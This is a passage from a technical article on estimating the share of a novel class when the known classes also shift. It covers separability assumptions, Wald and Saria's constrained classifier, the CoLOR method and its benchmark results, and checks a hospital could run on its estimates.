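Results 1 and 2 each occur in only one known disease and never in the new disease, so strong positivity holds under both explanations. The labelled and test data are also the same under both. A classifier that mislabels a fraction δ of patients under the first explanation mislabels 1 − δ under the second. Every algorithm therefore has an expected error of at least 50% under one of them.

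The novel share is 0.5 either way, so the proof is about which patients have the new disease, not how many. But if 30% of test patients had result 3 and 70% had result 4, the share would be ambiguous too, since it could be 0.7 or 0.3. Estimating each known disease's share from its own result would then give a third answer, 100% novel, because no test patient would have result 1 or 2.

### Keeping the novel class out of the labelled range

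Chaudhari and colleagues add a separability assumption. Some classifier must separate the novel class from the known ones without error, and any test input from the known classes must be one that the labelled data could contain. Read literally, the assumption does not rule out their own counterexample, where the result alone separates the new disease from the known ones and results 3 and 4 both occur in the labelled data.

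Wald and Saria state a version that works, in which the novel class also cannot produce any input that the labelled data could contain. This excludes both explanations in the table. The novel share is then the fraction of test data outside the range of the labelled data, because all novel examples and no known ones fall there. In the rash example, the 500 patients with neither sign give the correct share of 0.5, whatever fraction of the others have a rash.

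Separability is a weaker assumption about the known classes than an anchor set, but a much stronger one about the novel class. The anchor set estimate is F(A)/H(A) = κ∗H_T(A)/H(A), where H_T is the known class's distribution at test time. If the region A is known, the estimate therefore equals κ∗ as long as H_T(A) = H(A), and the novel class can overlap the known one everywhere outside A. Separability lets the known class's probabilities change freely but requires that the novel class not overlap it anywhere.

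The condition is slightly stricter than no overlap within the test data. Even if no test patient with the known disease has a rash, the new disease must not cause one, because rashes occur in the labelled data. The condition would also fail badly in the three-result blood test from the first section. All three results occur in the labelled data, so no test patient would fall outside the range of those data, and the estimated novel share would be zero when the true share was 0.6.

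Separability also gives only the total share of the known classes, not the share of each. If two known diseases can both cause a cough, and the fraction of each disease's patients who cough may change, the number of coughing patients no longer determines how many have each disease. A hospital could learn how many patients had a new disease without learning whether a known one, such as pneumonia, had become more common.

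### The left-hand end of the ROC curve

A finite sample cannot show exactly which inputs are possible, so Wald and Saria turn the condition into a training rule. They train a classifier to maximize the number of test examples it flags as novel, while flagging at most a small fraction β of the labelled examples.

The reason is a short piece of bookkeeping. A classifier's errors are the novel examples it misses and the known examples it flags. The missed fraction is the novel share minus the flagged fraction, plus the known examples among those flagged. Therefore

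error = novel share − fraction flagged + 2 × (fraction that is known and flagged).

The share of novel examples in the test data is fixed, so the analyst wants to flag many test examples as novel but few from known classes. The analyst can't count the known-class examples among those flagged, so uses labelled examples in their place.

This rule uses the left-hand end of the ROC curve from the second section, while estimators of the maximal proportion use the right-hand end. In the rash example, the best curve rises vertically from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), continues to (0.5, 0.8) and ends at (1, 1). The height of the vertical part is the novel share, 0.5. The slope of the last segment is 0.4, the mistaken estimate of the known share.

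The left-hand end has its own weakness, which is that a form of a known class that was rare in the labelled data may have become more common. Suppose 1% of labelled patients had an unusual form of the known disease, and 20% of current patients with the disease have it. A rule allowed to flag 1% of labelled patients can flag everyone with this form, which adds 100 known patients to the 500 novel ones. Wald and Saria therefore make the "Scarcity-of-Unicorns" assumption, that inputs that were rare in the labelled data have not become much more common among known test examples. They measure the change as twice the largest difference between a set's probability in the labelled data and its probability among known test examples, over all sets that the classifier could flag and that contain at most β of the labelled data. In this example it is at least 2 × (0.20 − 0.01) = 0.38.

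They prove that if that change is at most ε, the trained classifier's error exceeds the best possible error by at most 4ε + 2(β − β∗), plus terms that shrink as the samples grow, where β∗ is the fraction of labelled examples that the best classifier would flag. Under exact separability, ε is zero and β can shrink towards zero, so the error approaches that of the best classifier. The flagged fraction differs from the novel share by at most the classification error, so it converges to the true novel share if a perfect classifier is available.

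### CoLOR

Chaudhari and colleagues' method, CoLOR, adapts this rule to large networks and several known classes. Training a network directly to flag as many test examples as possible works poorly, because most of those examples may belong to known classes and the network memorises the wrong answers. CoLOR therefore reverses the rule. It sets a target for the fraction of test data to flag and trains the network to meet that target while flagging as few labelled examples as possible.

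The right target is unknown, so CoLOR trains for ten at once, from 2% to 45%. One network produces a shared representation of each input. Ten small output layers use this representation, each trained for a different target, while further outputs classify the known classes. On held-out data, the program discards every layer that flags 1% or more of the labelled examples, then keeps the remaining layer that flags the most test examples. CoLOR needs much less computation than Wald and Saria's earlier version, which trains a separate model for each target.

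The guarantee for CoLOR covers a simplified problem, with one known class, normally distributed data, a linear classifier and more features than examples. Under certain conditions, the area under the ROC curve for detecting novel examples is above 0.9 for the constrained rule and below 0.5 for a domain discriminator. Together, these conditions require the novel class to make up no more than one in 65,536 test examples. The theorem shows that a domain discriminator can fail where the constrained rule succeeds, but it doesn't apply to a novel share of 7%, which is typical of the experiments.

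### Experiments with changing classes

The main experiment used photographs of places from the SUN397 dataset. The known classes were kinds of indoor scene, such as shopping and dining places, and the novel class was a kind of natural landscape. To create background shift, Chaudhari and colleagues changed the mix of subtypes within the known classes, for example from bakeries towards banquet halls.

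The table shows average precision, the fraction of flagged examples that are novel, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. A random ranking would score about 0.07. All methods used the same pretrained image network.

| Method | Known classes unchanged | Known classes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| BODA | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PULSE | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 |

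The domain discriminator was perfect until the known classes changed. After that, both banquet halls and landscapes distinguished the test data from the labelled data, so the discriminator learned to detect both. Performance fell less with a better image network. With features from CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, the discriminator scored 0.87 and CoLOR scored 0.95 under the same kind of shift.

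CoLOR's lead was smaller on other data. On CIFAR-100, its average precision was 0.33, compared with 0.24 for the discriminator. On Amazon product reviews, it was 0.54, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative. In the Amazon data, the known reviews changed from one sentiment to the other between training and test, and the novel product categories were not fully separable from the known ones. On SUN397, the other methods caught up quickly once the novel share rose above 0.3.

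Wald and Saria tested their version on intensive-care records, treating one condition at a time as the novel group and changing the mix of the others between training and test. Their method had the highest average precision in 13 of 15 runs. It had no advantage over the alternatives when the mix stayed the same.

These scores measure ranking, and a method can rank images well but estimate the novel share poorly. In one SUN397 setting, about 6% of the test images were novel. Over five runs, CoLOR's selected output layers flagged between 8% and 18% of the test images, although each flagged fewer than 1% of the labelled images. Even if they caught every novel image, they also flagged roughly 2% to 13% of the known ones. The rule would do this if some scenes were rare in the labelled data but common in the test data. A hospital that used the flagged fraction as its estimate could report three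 times the true number of new cases.

### What a hospital could notice

The most direct check is to run the estimator on data that contain no novel class. The hospital could use records from the year before the new disease appeared, if they are more recent than the labelled ones. In the rash example, if patients had already started coming in sooner, the estimated known share for that year would be 0.8 instead of 1. Estimates can fall below 1 through sampling error alone, so the hospital should also split its labelled data at random and run the estimator with one half as the test set. A clear gap between the two estimates means the known disease has changed.

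The hospital could correct for the change by dividing the new estimate by the old one, which gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. This works only if the change has stayed the same and the new disease doesn't overlap the region with the lowest ratio. It doesn't help with a change that arrived with the new disease, as happened when the pandemic altered who came to hospital.

Comparing the two ends of the ROC curve is less conclusive. In the rash example, the left-hand end gives a novel share of 0.5 and the right-hand end gives 0.6. The difference could mean that the known disease has changed, or that it has not changed and 100 of 600 patients with the new disease have swollen glands.

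A formal test of invariance faces the same ambiguity. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a test for data with a single known class. It takes the known share as given and uses it to set how many unlabelled examples to select, choosing those most similar to the labelled ones. It then checks whether the labelled examples could be a random sample from the two groups combined.

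Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled patients, split evenly between rash and swollen glands. With the true share of 0.5, the test would select 200 patients with a rash and 300 with swollen glands. The combined group would then have 700 and 800, and a difference that large from an even split is unlikely to be chance. With the estimated share of 0.4, the test would select 200 of each, and the combined group would match the labelled patients perfectly, so the test would miss the change that made the estimate wrong.

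This happens for any change in the known class, because an unchanged known class with share κ(F|H) plus some novel class always fits the data exactly. The two samples alone are therefore not enough to tell a changed known disease from a real novel class. CoLOR has the same problem when the change moves known patients outside the labelled range. If a new X-ray machine produces images unlike any in the labelled set, CoLOR may count every patient scanned on it as novel.

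Only labels from the test data can settle such cases, but a few may be enough if the hospital chooses the right patients. In the rash example, the estimate of 0.4 implies that a third of the 300 patients with swollen glands have the new disease. If that were true, the chance that ten of them chosen at random all had the known disease would be less than 2%.
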